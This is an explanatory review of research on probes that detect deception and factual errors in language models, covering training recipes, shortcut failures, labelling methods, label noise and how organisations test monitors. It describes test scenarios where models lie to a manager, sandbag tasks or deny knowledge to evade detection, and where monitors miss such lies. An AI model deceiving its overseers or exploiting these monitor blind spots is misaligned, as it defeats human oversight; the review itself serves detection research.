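The usual training recipe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it turns one factual statement into a pair of training examples. The designer puts the statement after the prompt "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", then after the same prompt with "deceptive" in place of "honest". In both cases, software inserts the statement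 as if the model had written it.

The designer discards the last five tokens, so the text may stop at "The blue whale is the", before the statement becomes true or false. The hidden states of the remaining tokens are the training examples, labelled y = 1 after the deceptive prompt and y = 0 after the honest one. Logistic regression then finds a direction that separates the two classes. To score a response, the monitor averages the probe's scores over its tokens. The designer sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of ordinary answers from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions.

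The tests give the model a reason to mislead. In one, a model acting as a trader uses an illegal tip and then has to report to its manager. In another, called sandbagging, the model deliberately does badly on certain tasks. Natarajan and colleagues report that the 2025 probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests like these, even though it was trained on simple facts.

The probe's recall is less certain. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the experiment in *Did you lie?*. They could reproduce the published recall of 96% on role-play scenarios, at a 1% false-alarm rate, only by copying an apparent mistake in the original code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the monitor judges each response by its average token score. With the threshold set correctly, recall was 73%.

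### What instructed lies teach a probe

Instructed lies about simple facts are deception research's equivalent of trivia questions. They are easy to produce and label, because the instruction determines the label, and probes easily separate them from honest answers. But since the label always matches the instruction, a probe trained on pairs of honest and deceptive prompts may learn to detect the instruction or the assigned role rather than deception. A probe trained on true and false answers may instead learn to detect falsity, or merely that an answer is unlikely.

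von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested for such shortcuts with 8,916 responses from three models. Each model answered factual questions once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther. The researchers first scored each answer after the prompt that had produced it. They then put both answers after the character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer gave away the label.

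A separate test set truth against obedience. It asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, and offered the probe "(13)", which is right but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe's training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs (2025 recipe) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
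| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt's facts | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own mix | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The instruction-pair probe scores below chance when the true and false answers share a prompt. A score near zero in the last column means the probe classifies a true answer, given despite an instruction to lie, as the lie.

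The same confusion can arise in more realistic settings. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, even if that meant leaving things out. The model truthfully answered a question about software problems in the 737 MAX, but the instruction-pair probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

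The shared-prompt test is somewhat artificial because a model playing a flat-earther would rarely write the truthful answer. It also counts a character's false statements as lies, even though the user may have asked for the character. But the last row of the table shows that better training data can solve much of the problem. Von Klinski and colleagues started with simple true and false statements, then added questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer. They labelled every answer by whether it was correct, so obedience to the prompt and the likelihood of the answer no longer predicted the label.

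The perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, since the training data was designed to remove that shortcut. The 0.98 on characters is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters. Other shortcuts probably remain. With Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on every test for a specific shortcut but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

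### Two thousand probes

To find out which design choices matter most, Natarajan and colleagues trained about 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. They varied the pair of system prompts, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of the statements. But the result would be the same if the probes detected the wording of an instruction, and the tests by von Klinski and colleagues make that explanation a serious possibility.

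They then wrote prompt pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets:

| Dataset | Standard prompts, AUROC | Best type-specific prompts, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
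| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single probe averaged 0.721, a gain of only 0.032 over the standard prompts. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset gave a gain of 0.108.

The larger gain is an upper limit because the researchers chose each probe after seeing all the probes' test scores. An operator can't do that without labelled examples of the deception in question. Choosing the highest scorer also favours probes that scored well by chance. If 16 probes were equally good and chance moved each score independently by about 0.03, the highest score would be about 0.05 too high on average.

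Luck doesn't explain the whole gain, though. The probe that did best on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. In new scenarios that the researchers generated for each type of deception, the probe meant for that type beat the standard probe in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three in eight. However, the researchers instructed the model to deceive in these scenarios, as in the training data, so the test doesn't show that an operator could choose the right probe in advance for deception that nobody instructed.

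Even choosing the best prompts closes only about a third of the gap to probes trained on examples from the test datasets. Those probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, though some of these near-perfect scores may come from quirks of each dataset.

### Lies that nobody asked for

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed lies directly with spontaneous ones. Llama-3.1-70B received a scenario containing a fact and then a question about that fact. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive. In the spontaneous version, the scenario only gave it an incentive to deceive. The best AUROCs were:

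| Trained on | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous deception | 0.999 | 0.981 |

Transfer is good in both directions, which suggests that probes can learn something useful from instructed lies. But the two sets of scenarios had a similar format, which probably helped.

The probe did much worse when it also had to identify the type of deception. After training on instructed examples, it correctly identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but over 99% of honest answers. When trained on spontaneous examples and tested on instructed ones, it correctly identified at least 92% of each class.

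Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that learns them can also handle the obvious cases. The spontaneous answers also had noisier labels, which may have helped, because another language model judged them, while the labels for the other answers came from the instruction. The study covers only one model, and GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios.

Spontaneous lies are hard to collect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a compromise in which researchers add an instruction to deceive while the model writes, then hide that instruction from the judge that labels the response. Between 27% and 29% of the deceptive responses needed no instruction. The deceptive responses were shorter on average than the truthful ones, so a probe could still learn to use length as a cue.

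An advantage of this approach is that the model writes the lies itself. In the instruction-pair recipe, researchers supply the text, which makes it "off-policy". *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) cites *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that probes perform worse when they train on text the monitored model did not generate. This is likely because the hidden states then come from situations that rarely occur in use. For example, a model told to deceive would seldom choose to state a plain truth about whales.

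It is less clear how much the source of the training text matters. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports a small benefit for a related tool, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Replacing web text with the monitored model's own reasoning raised the tool's chance-adjusted score from 0.244 to 0.274. But the best probe in the tests by von Klinski and colleagues was trained entirely on supplied text. Removing misleading cues from the training data may matter more than who wrote it.

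### Choosing which directions to use

A probe can also fail on unfamiliar deception because it relies on the wrong part of the hidden state. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states from role-play scenarios and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They described each hidden state by its position along 100 principal components, the directions along which the training data varied most.

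Probes trained on the test scenarios using only these components scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the components contained enough information to detect deception, but the role-play probe weighted them badly. To find out how much better the role-play probe could do, the researchers added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the score on labelled target examples. The probe's weights still came only from role-play.

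The researchers also tried a method that needs no target labels. GPT-5 mini read the role-play examples at each end of a component, described the contrast, and rated how likely the component was to help detect unfamiliar deception. The researchers kept the 19 components that received the highest rating in each of two runs.

| Components used | Reporting an insider trade, AUROC | Sandbagging, AUROC |
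|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by GPT-5 mini | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| 13–15 chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

GPT-5 mini's choices closed 78% of the gap to the bottom row for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. On a third test, in which the model had to confirm an earlier lie about insider trading, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

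The bottom row is another upper bound, because it uses labels from the target scenario. The descriptions are an imperfect guide to what transfers. GPT-5 mini gave a high rating to a contrast between denying something and giving details, which helped on both tests. But it gave a low rating to a contrast between medical-leave language and project updates, which the label-based search also chose for both tests. The study used one model and 231 role-play examples, so the method needs testing on other models and datasets.

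### When the lie is "I don't know"

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest responses that four models wrote. Al Zami et al. report that instruction-pair probes perform near chance on most of the benchmark's seven datasets when the threshold flags 1% of ordinary answers.

In the hardest dataset, models must say whether they know the answers to hazardous questions. When they lie, they usually deny knowing an answer they have given correctly elsewhere. The benchmark's instruction-pair probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12, which means it rated an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie about 88% of the time. A probe at a deeper layer ranked the answers well but flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold.

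The same denial can be a lie or an honest answer. In Llama's responses, "I do not know the answer." appears 78 times as a lie and 112 times as an honest answer. Yet a rule that flags every denial scores 0.916 on the whole dataset, because most of the honest answers aren't denials. A detector can therefore score well on this dataset without detecting what the model knows.

Al Zami and colleagues built a probe for this problem. They used 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and followed every question with the same denials. They took the difference between the average hidden states for the two sets as a "knowledge direction". It separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. At thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers,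 none of the six detectors they compared caught half the lies on any model.

Cooney and colleagues found that monitors had a similar weakness on 13 models they trained to hide something. One such model assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates her sentences into French, but denies knowing her gender when asked. The instruction-pair probe's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers left unflagged, fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models, where guessing gives 0.5. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a shift in the scores probably accounts for part of the drop in balanced accuracy.

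When the researchers merely prompted an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, the probe's balanced accuracy was still 0.50, so training the model to lie wasn't the only cause. A probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" scored 0.85 on the prompted version but had a median of 0.65 across the trained models. Training did seem to affect that probe.

Probes can transfer better to prompted lies with other motives, at least when the lie is a wrong answer to a trivia question. Cooney and colleagues used 64 different prompts to make models lie about TriviaQA questions, through pressure, role-play and direct instruction. Across 31 models, the instruction-pair probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84, and it tended to do better on more capable models.

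### Deciding what counts as deception

All these scores depend on labels for deception, which nobody can observe directly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a typical rule for instructed lies, which counts a reply as a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The rule excludes most honest mistakes, but it gives the same label to a model that is trying to mislead someone and one that is following an instruction.

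Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that detecting strategic deception requires distinguishing it from reflexive behaviour that also misleads. In strategic deception, a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They compare it with bluffing in poker. An opossum playing dead also misleads, but by reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may be more like the opossum.

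Role-play also makes labels uncertain. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, although the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

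A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. After most MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing was enough to change its answer. A monitor trained to treat any difference between answers with and without the Qwen prompt as a lie would count the false identity as one, but Smith and colleagues think it is better described as a sincere mistake.

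Labels based on a model's written reasoning avoid some of this guesswork, since the model may state its plan to deceive. But any deception the model doesn't write down is labelled honest. Cooney and colleagues used written reasoning to verify their trained models' beliefs, and acknowledge that this favoured a detector that reads the reasoning. They also point out that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so test sets will tend to contain lies that some method can already detect.

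A more modest goal is to detect statements that contradict what the model says when it has no reason to lie, as the probe by von Klinski and colleagues does. This makes labelling easier but misses some deception, because a model can mislead by leaving something out without saying anything false. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found a similar limit for detectors that use only text. Their performance fell to near chance when the labels depended on the writer's belief and the deceptive texts could be factually accurate.

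### One general detector or several targeted ones

Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and train a probe for each. The best argument for this is their result on MASK's known facts, where the right prompts raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. But when Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied training pairs from related work by the same group, median balanced accuracy on their mixed set of lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy improved for some models and got much worse for others.

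Using several probes also produces more false alarms than using one. Five independent probes that each flag 1% of honest answers would together flag almost 5%. To keep the total at 1%, each could flag only 0.2%. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a general probe with the average AUROC of 0.721 from Natarajan and colleagues would catch about 7% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. A perfectly matched probe with an AUROC of 0.797 would catch 12% at the same rate but only 4% at 0.2%. The actual loss in detection would be smaller, since the other probes would catch some of the same lies and many of their false alarms would overlap.

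Probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, trickery, white lies and false alarms gave scores with correlations between 0.84 and 0.97, so using six separate probes would probably add little to using one.

Probes trained on several kinds of falsehood at once provide evidence for a general detector. One example is the all-domain probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, which also worked on sycophantic lies. The test used new examples of the kinds of lie the probe had trained on, so it doesn't show that the probe would recognise an unfamiliar kind. Al Zami and colleagues ran a harder test on Llama, in which they trained a probe on all but one of their datasets and tested it on the one left out. Excluding denials of hazardous knowledge, the average AUROC on the left-out datasets was about 0.92.

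For direct lies, a single probe trained on varied examples therefore looks like a better starting point than several narrow ones. A targeted probe makes sense for a risk that the general probe misses, such as a sales assistant that leaves out fees. Luikham's results suggest training the targeted probe on conversations in which the assistant had an incentive to omit the fees, because a probe trained on instructed omissions detected fewer than half of the spontaneous ones.

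## How answers are labelled and what wrong labels do

Reliable labels for an error monitor are hard to produce, even though they don't depend on what the model intended. A probe is trained on one set of labels and its AUROC is computed on another, so wrong labels can make the monitor less accurate, its AUROC misleading, or both.

Trivia is easy to label because a short script can look for the known answer, such as "Egypt" for the El Alamein question. Suppose instead that a customer asks a shop's chatbot, "Can I return sale shoes I've worn once?", and it replies, "Yes, within 14 days, but you'll get store credit and you'll need the receipt." There is no answer key, so someone has to find the returns policy and the sale terms, make sure both applied on the date of purchase, and check four statements. Two experienced employees might still disagree about whether one wearing rules out a return.

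Multi-hop questions fall between trivia and enterprise tasks in how hard they are to label. The final answer is often as short as a trivia answer, but checking it doesn't show whether the model reached it by sound steps.

### Matching words

The cheapest method compares the model's answer with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts:

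ROUGE-L = 2 × (words in the shared sequence) / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Researchers then pick a threshold above which an answer counts as correct. The studies that Santilli and colleagues reviewed used thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. *The Illusion of Progress* uses 0.3 and gives examples of what goes wrong:

| Question asks for | Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-L | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
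| Year *Pride and Prejudice* was written | 1813 | "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." | 0.15 | wrong |
| Something a topographic map shows | Relief | Elevation | 0 | wrong |
| Episodes in a season of *Grey's Anatomy* | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | correct |

Penalising long answers is the most common of these failures. If the reference is a single word, an answer of six or more words has a ROUGE score of at most 0.29, so it is marked wrong even if it is correct. Mistral-7B often answers in full sentences. On Natural Questions, ROUGE marked 7.8% of its answers correct, while an LLM judge (a language model used to label answers) marked 39.0% correct. ROUGE therefore marked wrong at least four fifths of the answers that the judge marked correct.

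Changing the labels also changed the detectors' AUROCs, sometimes drastically:

| Detector | Mistral, Natural Questions: ROUGE labels | Same answers: judge labels | Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA: ROUGE labels | Same answers: judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| EigenScore | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

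The paper's headline figure, a 45.9% drop, comes from perplexity's scores on Mistral. It is calculated as a percentage of the lower score; as a percentage of the original score, the drop is 31%. On Llama's trivia answers, perplexity and semantic entropy score higher with the judge's labels, so ROUGE's word matching doesn't always inflate a detector's score. None of these detectors needs training, so the comparison doesn't directly show how ROUGE labels affect a trained probe.

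One fix is to measure how much of the reference appears in the answer, regardless of the answer's length. Santilli and colleagues found that this measure agreed with people much better than most word-matching measures, but a model can raise its score by listing several answers. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of checks that take little compute. Software accepts any answer that contains the reference, then applies a similarity score to the remaining answers. The first check would accept "It came out in 1811, not 1813" when the reference is 1813. The researchers also had a 7B judge label every answer, and used those labels to train their main probes.

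### Entailment models and LLM judges

An entailment model, such as the commonly used AlignScore, estimates whether one text supports another, so it can recognise a paraphrase. An LLM judge takes the question, the reference and the answer as input and outputs a verdict.

Srey and colleagues compared these methods with one human annotator, who labelled 100 of Qwen3-8B's answers from each of three datasets and searched the web when necessary. The table gives raw agreement as a percentage and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two labellers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree.

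| Method | TriviaQA | PopQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.68 (85%) | 0.76 (95%) | 0.23 (55%) |
| AlignScore | 0.73 (87%) | 0.76 (95%) | 0.22 (60%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as judge | 0.96 (98%) | 0.88 (97%) | 0.82 (94%) |

Word matching is tolerable for labelling trivia answers but close to useless on SciQ's science questions, perhaps because there are more ways to phrase a scientific answer than a name. Probes trained on the judge's labels also had the highest AUROCs, but the comparison favours them because the judge also labelled the test answers.

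A judge that works on short answers can fail on longer texts. When Srey and colleagues had Gemini label claims from longer texts about books, it marked every claim in the sample as true, which gave a kappa of 0. Most of the claims probably were true, since GPT-5.4 mini, which the researchers used instead, accepted 89% of Qwen3-8B's claims about books. A judge can therefore agree with people most of the time and still miss every error. GPT-5.4 mini had reference material only for the main set of biographies, and labelled claims about other subjects from its own knowledge.

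Labels depend on the judge's instructions as well as on the judge model. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses 900 human-labelled question-and-answer pairs to distinguish matching the reference from being factually correct. If a question has three good answers and the reference lists one, a strict judge will reject the other two. In that study, strict matching mostly produced false positives, meaning correct answers labelled as hallucinations.

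Other comparisons with human ratings also favour LLM judges. Santilli and colleagues collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers, and LLM judges and AlignScore matched those ratings most closely. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the judge's agreement with people was 0.72 and ROUGE's was 0.14, but the researchers chose answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE would do better on an ordinary sample. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge against human ratings before using it on a new task.

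### Judges that search the web

Long answers have no reference answer to match, so Obeso and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet a search engine to check them. The model picked out names, dates, citations and similar details, looked for evidence, and labelled each detail "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted details with either of the last two labels as hallucinated.

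A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. With so few labels, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. In a larger check, a model rephrased Wikipedia passages and planted 904 errors in them. Claude found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Wikipedia facts are unusually easy to look up, so the labels on ordinary answers may be worse.

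This method has no public source to search for private facts. If the shop's chatbot writes "Our Leeds store also takes returns", and no public page mentions it, the right label under these rules is "Insufficient Information", which counts as a hallucination even if the statement is true. A probe trained on such labels would tend to learn to flag details only the company knows as errors. A similar problem led Paudel and colleagues to treat enterprise knowledge as a separate category. A firm could let the judge search its internal records, but the labels would then be only as complete and current as those records.

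### Answers, claims, entities and steps

Li and colleagues gave each response in OpenHalDet a single label because they found smaller units hard to define consistently across tasks as different as coding and summarization. This makes longer answers more likely to be labelled wrong. If a model gets 5% of its claims wrong, and the errors are independent, about 40% of its ten-claim answers will contain at least one error.

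Labelling each claim separately avoids this, but someone has to decide where one claim ends and how precise it must be. Srey and colleagues used one language model to split texts into claims and another to label them. They told the second model to reject any claim that was vague, approximate or only partly supported, a stricter standard than many readers would apply.

Entity labels attach to exact words, so a monitor can flag a name as the model writes it. But a false statement can consist entirely of real entities. "Elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" contains a real academy and a real year, but may be false of the person in question. In such cases, Claude sometimes labelled the whole phrase. Only part of a labelled phrase may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002", so the training method of Obeso and colleagues gradually shifts weight to the highest-scoring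 token in each phrase.

Written reasoning needs two labels per step because, as in the "Katherine" example, a true step can build on a mistake.

Studies also differ in how they label refusals to answer. OpenHalDet leaves them out, while *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations. In one of its tests, Llama-3.1-8B declined 692 of 3,610 questions, and these refusals made up about 27% of the answers labelled as hallucinations. A detector could score much better on that test by recognising "I don't know". Salehmohamed and colleagues label a refusal as correct when the supplied passage doesn't contain the answer. This is the closest match to office work, where "I can't find that in the policy" is correct only if the passages don't cover the question. A firm would be better off giving refusals their own label and deciding later how to score them.

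Even human experts on a firm's own documents disagree about some labels. The three annotators in *The Illusion of Progress* had a kappa of 0.80 on short factual answers, and contract clauses are likely to cause more disputes. Some disagreements are slips, and two reviewers who each make independent mistakes on 5% of answers will disagree on about 10%. Others arise because the policy is ambiguous, which a majority vote would hide. If the firm keeps each reviewer's label, it can calculate the monitor's score with and without the disputed answers.

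### Random mistakes in the labels

Suppose a share a of the answers labelled wrong are really right, and a share b of those labelled right are really wrong. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) describes a general form of this model, in which each labelled class is a mixture of the two true classes. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the monitor's scores, their effect on AUROC follows from the pairs being compared:

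| The pair really contains | Share of pairs | Chance that the answer labelled wrong scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| a wrong and a right answer, labelled correctly | (1 − a)(1 − b) | true AUROC |
| a wrong and a right answer, with the labels swapped | ab | 1 − true AUROC |
| two wrong or two right answers | the rest | 0.5 |

Adding these up gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

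With 10% mislabelled in each class, a true AUROC of 0.90 appears as 0.82.

Wrong labels could account for some of the gap between trivia and harder tasks. Suppose a monitor has a true AUROC of 0.92 on both trivia and document questions. If 2% of the labels in each class are wrong on trivia and 15% on documents, it will appear to score 0.90 on trivia and 0.79 on documents. Calculating how much of the published gap comes from wrong labels would require the label error rate in each class for every dataset, which most benchmarks don't report.

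The shares a and b differ from the judge's error rates, and a can be much larger when wrong answers are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the judge mislabels 10% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It then labels 180 answers as wrong, but 90 of them are right, so a is 50%. It labels the other 820 as right, but 10 of them are wrong, so b is about 1%. With these labels, a monitor with a true AUROC of 0.90 appears to score 0.70.

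Real labelling mistakes are rarely this random. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested several kinds of label noise, all at 15%, on answers based on retrieved documents. Random flips made detectors look worse than they were, because many fell on easy answers that the detectors had judged correctly. Mistakes by a language model or a dissenting annotator had a different effect. The paper suggests this is because they fall on borderline answers, where the detectors also make mistakes in both directions.

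### Mistakes that follow length or style

Santilli and colleagues proved that random label errors add noise without favouring any detector, but errors correlated with something that also affects a detector's output can raise or lower its score.

Suppose half of a model's answers are long and half are short, and half of each group are correct. A word-matching rule labels every long answer wrong and labels every short one accurately. A monitor that flags answers as wrong only because they are long has a true AUROC of 0.50, but it scores 0.83 against these labels, because two thirds of the answers labelled wrong are long and all those labelled right are short. This effect could explain how length reached 0.93 on Mistral's answers. A labeller that favoured long, detailed answers would have the opposite effect and make the same monitor look worse than guessing.

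LLM judges are less sensitive to length, but they may respond to vocabulary or writing style. This especially affects trained probes, which can learn a judge's biases from the training labels and then score higher on test labels that share those biases. Santilli and colleagues also warn against using one language model as both the judge and part of the detector.

The long-answer scores that Obeso and colleagues reported may have been raised by mistakes that Claude, which labelled the answers, shared with the monitors. In their Wikipedia test, Claude gave the right label to every planted error it picked out, so its wrong labels were all false alarms. If a fifth of the details in a test were fabricated and Claude flagged 16% of the rest, about 39% of its "hallucinated" labels would be wrong. If those mistakes were random, even a perfect monitor would score only about 0.81. The Llama-3.3-70B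 probes scored 0.87 and 0.90 on LongFact, both above that.

There are harmless explanations. More than a fifth of details may be fabricated, or Claude may make fewer labelling mistakes on ordinary answers. But an obscure true fact is hard to find on the web and unfamiliar to the model, so the labeller and the probe could easily both flag it wrongly. Relabelling 224 answers with Claude Opus 4 changed the scores by only about 0.01, which is somewhat reassuring, but two Claude models may make the same mistakes.

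Leaving out doubtful cases can also raise a monitor's score. For TriviaQA, Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions the model got right every time or wrong every time. This gives cleaner labels, but it removes the questions the model answers inconsistently. The long-answer tests had no such filter, so filtering may explain part of the difference between the linear probe's 0.95 on trivia and 0.87 on LongFact.

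### How many labels a probe needs

Training a probe takes few labels. Srey and colleagues found that 256 or fewer labelled answers were enough in their in-domain tests. At five minutes per answer, one person could label 256 in about 21 hours.

Claims in longer texts show the limits of this. Srey and colleagues also varied the number of labels in their test on Qwen3-8B's biographies, again scoring the linear probes on other biography claims and on the eight other sets of texts:

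| Training labels | Same set, AUROC | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 128 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 256 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| None (entropy of the word probabilities) | 0.67 | 0.68 |

With 64 labels, the probe is slightly worse than a method that needs no labels. With 256, it is clearly better on the kind of text it was trained on but still worse on other kinds. A firm's labels therefore need to come from its own material.

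Trivia labels are a poor substitute for labels on long answers. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, however many trivia examples were added. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on trivia. Labels on one model's answers can also be used to train a probe for another model. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B scored within 0.02 of its usual result when it was trained on labelled Llama-3.1-8B answers instead of Mistral's own. A firm that changes models may therefore be able to keep its labelled answers and run them through the new model to get new hidden states.

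Training can also tolerate some random label errors. In the formula above, measured AUROC rises with true AUROC as long as a + b is below 1, so the probe that ranks best on the noisy labels also ranks best on the true ones. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits this result to earlier work, and *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) derives a version of it. The guarantee assumes unlimited data. For a simple probe based on the difference between the two groups' average hidden states, random errors multiply the expected difference by 1 − a − b, so matching the precision of clean labels takes roughly 1/(1 − a − b)² times as many examples. With 10% of each class mislabelled, the probe needs about 1.6 times as many. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, however, 15% label noise hurt a fine-tuned detector whether or not the mistakes were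 random.

Labelling mistakes matter more in a test set than in a training set. Hundreds of training labels jointly determine the probe's weights, so a few random mistakes partly cancel out, but mistakes in the test labels directly affect the reported score. A test set can also be too small. If 5% of 256 answers are wrong, recall is measured on only about 13 wrong answers.

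## Testing a monitor inside an organisation

A few hundred labelled answers may be enough to train a probe, but testing one takes far more, and the test has to resemble the work the monitor will do. The organisation also has to decide before testing what will happen to flagged answers, because the same monitor could be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. If the shop's chatbot holds back every flagged answer until an employee has checked it, each false alarm takes a few minutes of staff time and keeps a customer waiting. If the chatbot shows flagged answers with a warning instead, false alarms do little harm at first, but customers will learn to ignore the warning.

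Before looking at any scores, the firm should write down what happens to a flagged answer and which errors it most needs to catch. Natarajan and colleagues give similar advice about deception monitors.

### What the test should contain

The core of the test is a random sample of the answers the system really gives. Without one, the firm can't tell how often the system is wrong or how often the monitor will raise a false alarm. But a random sample contains few difficult cases, so the firm should also build sets around them and report the results for each set separately:

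| Extra test set | Example from the shop |
|---|---|
| Correct answers that resemble errors | "14 days", when most shops allow 30 |
| Errors that resemble correct answers | The right return terms for the wrong product |
| Multi-step questions | Can I return sale shoes that I bought with a gift card? |
| Long documents | A question about one clause in a 60-page supplier contract |
| Multi-turn conversations | A customer mentions the sale in the first message and asks about a refund in the sixth |

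Hard negatives are correct answers that resemble errors. They matter because a monitor can have a low false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic but a much higher one on the questions staff find most sensitive.

The firm should also break down the results by department and question type, because a combined score can rise simply from mixing easy and hard groups. If legal questions make up 3% of traffic, a monitor could fail on all of them without much effect on the combined score.

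Customers ask the same things repeatedly, so a random split will put near-copies of the training questions in the test set. All versions of a question should stay on one side of the split, and so should all questions about the same contract.

### How Google tested its Gemini probes

Google has put probes into live versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues describe the tests that informed this deployment. The probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, so their error rates are weak evidence of how well a probe would catch wrong answers, but the design of the tests is still a useful template.

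The researchers trained on 3,175 short or multi-turn prompts, set the threshold on a narrower validation set, and tested on nine sets. The table gives error rates on seven of them for the windowed probe they selected and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read each prompt and judged whether it was an attack. For harmless prompts the error rate is the share flagged, and for attacks it is the share missed.

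| Test set | In training? | Used to set the threshold? | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | yes | yes | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | yes | no | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations | yes | no | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Ordinary long prompts | no | no | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks | yes | no | 26.3% | 13.5% |
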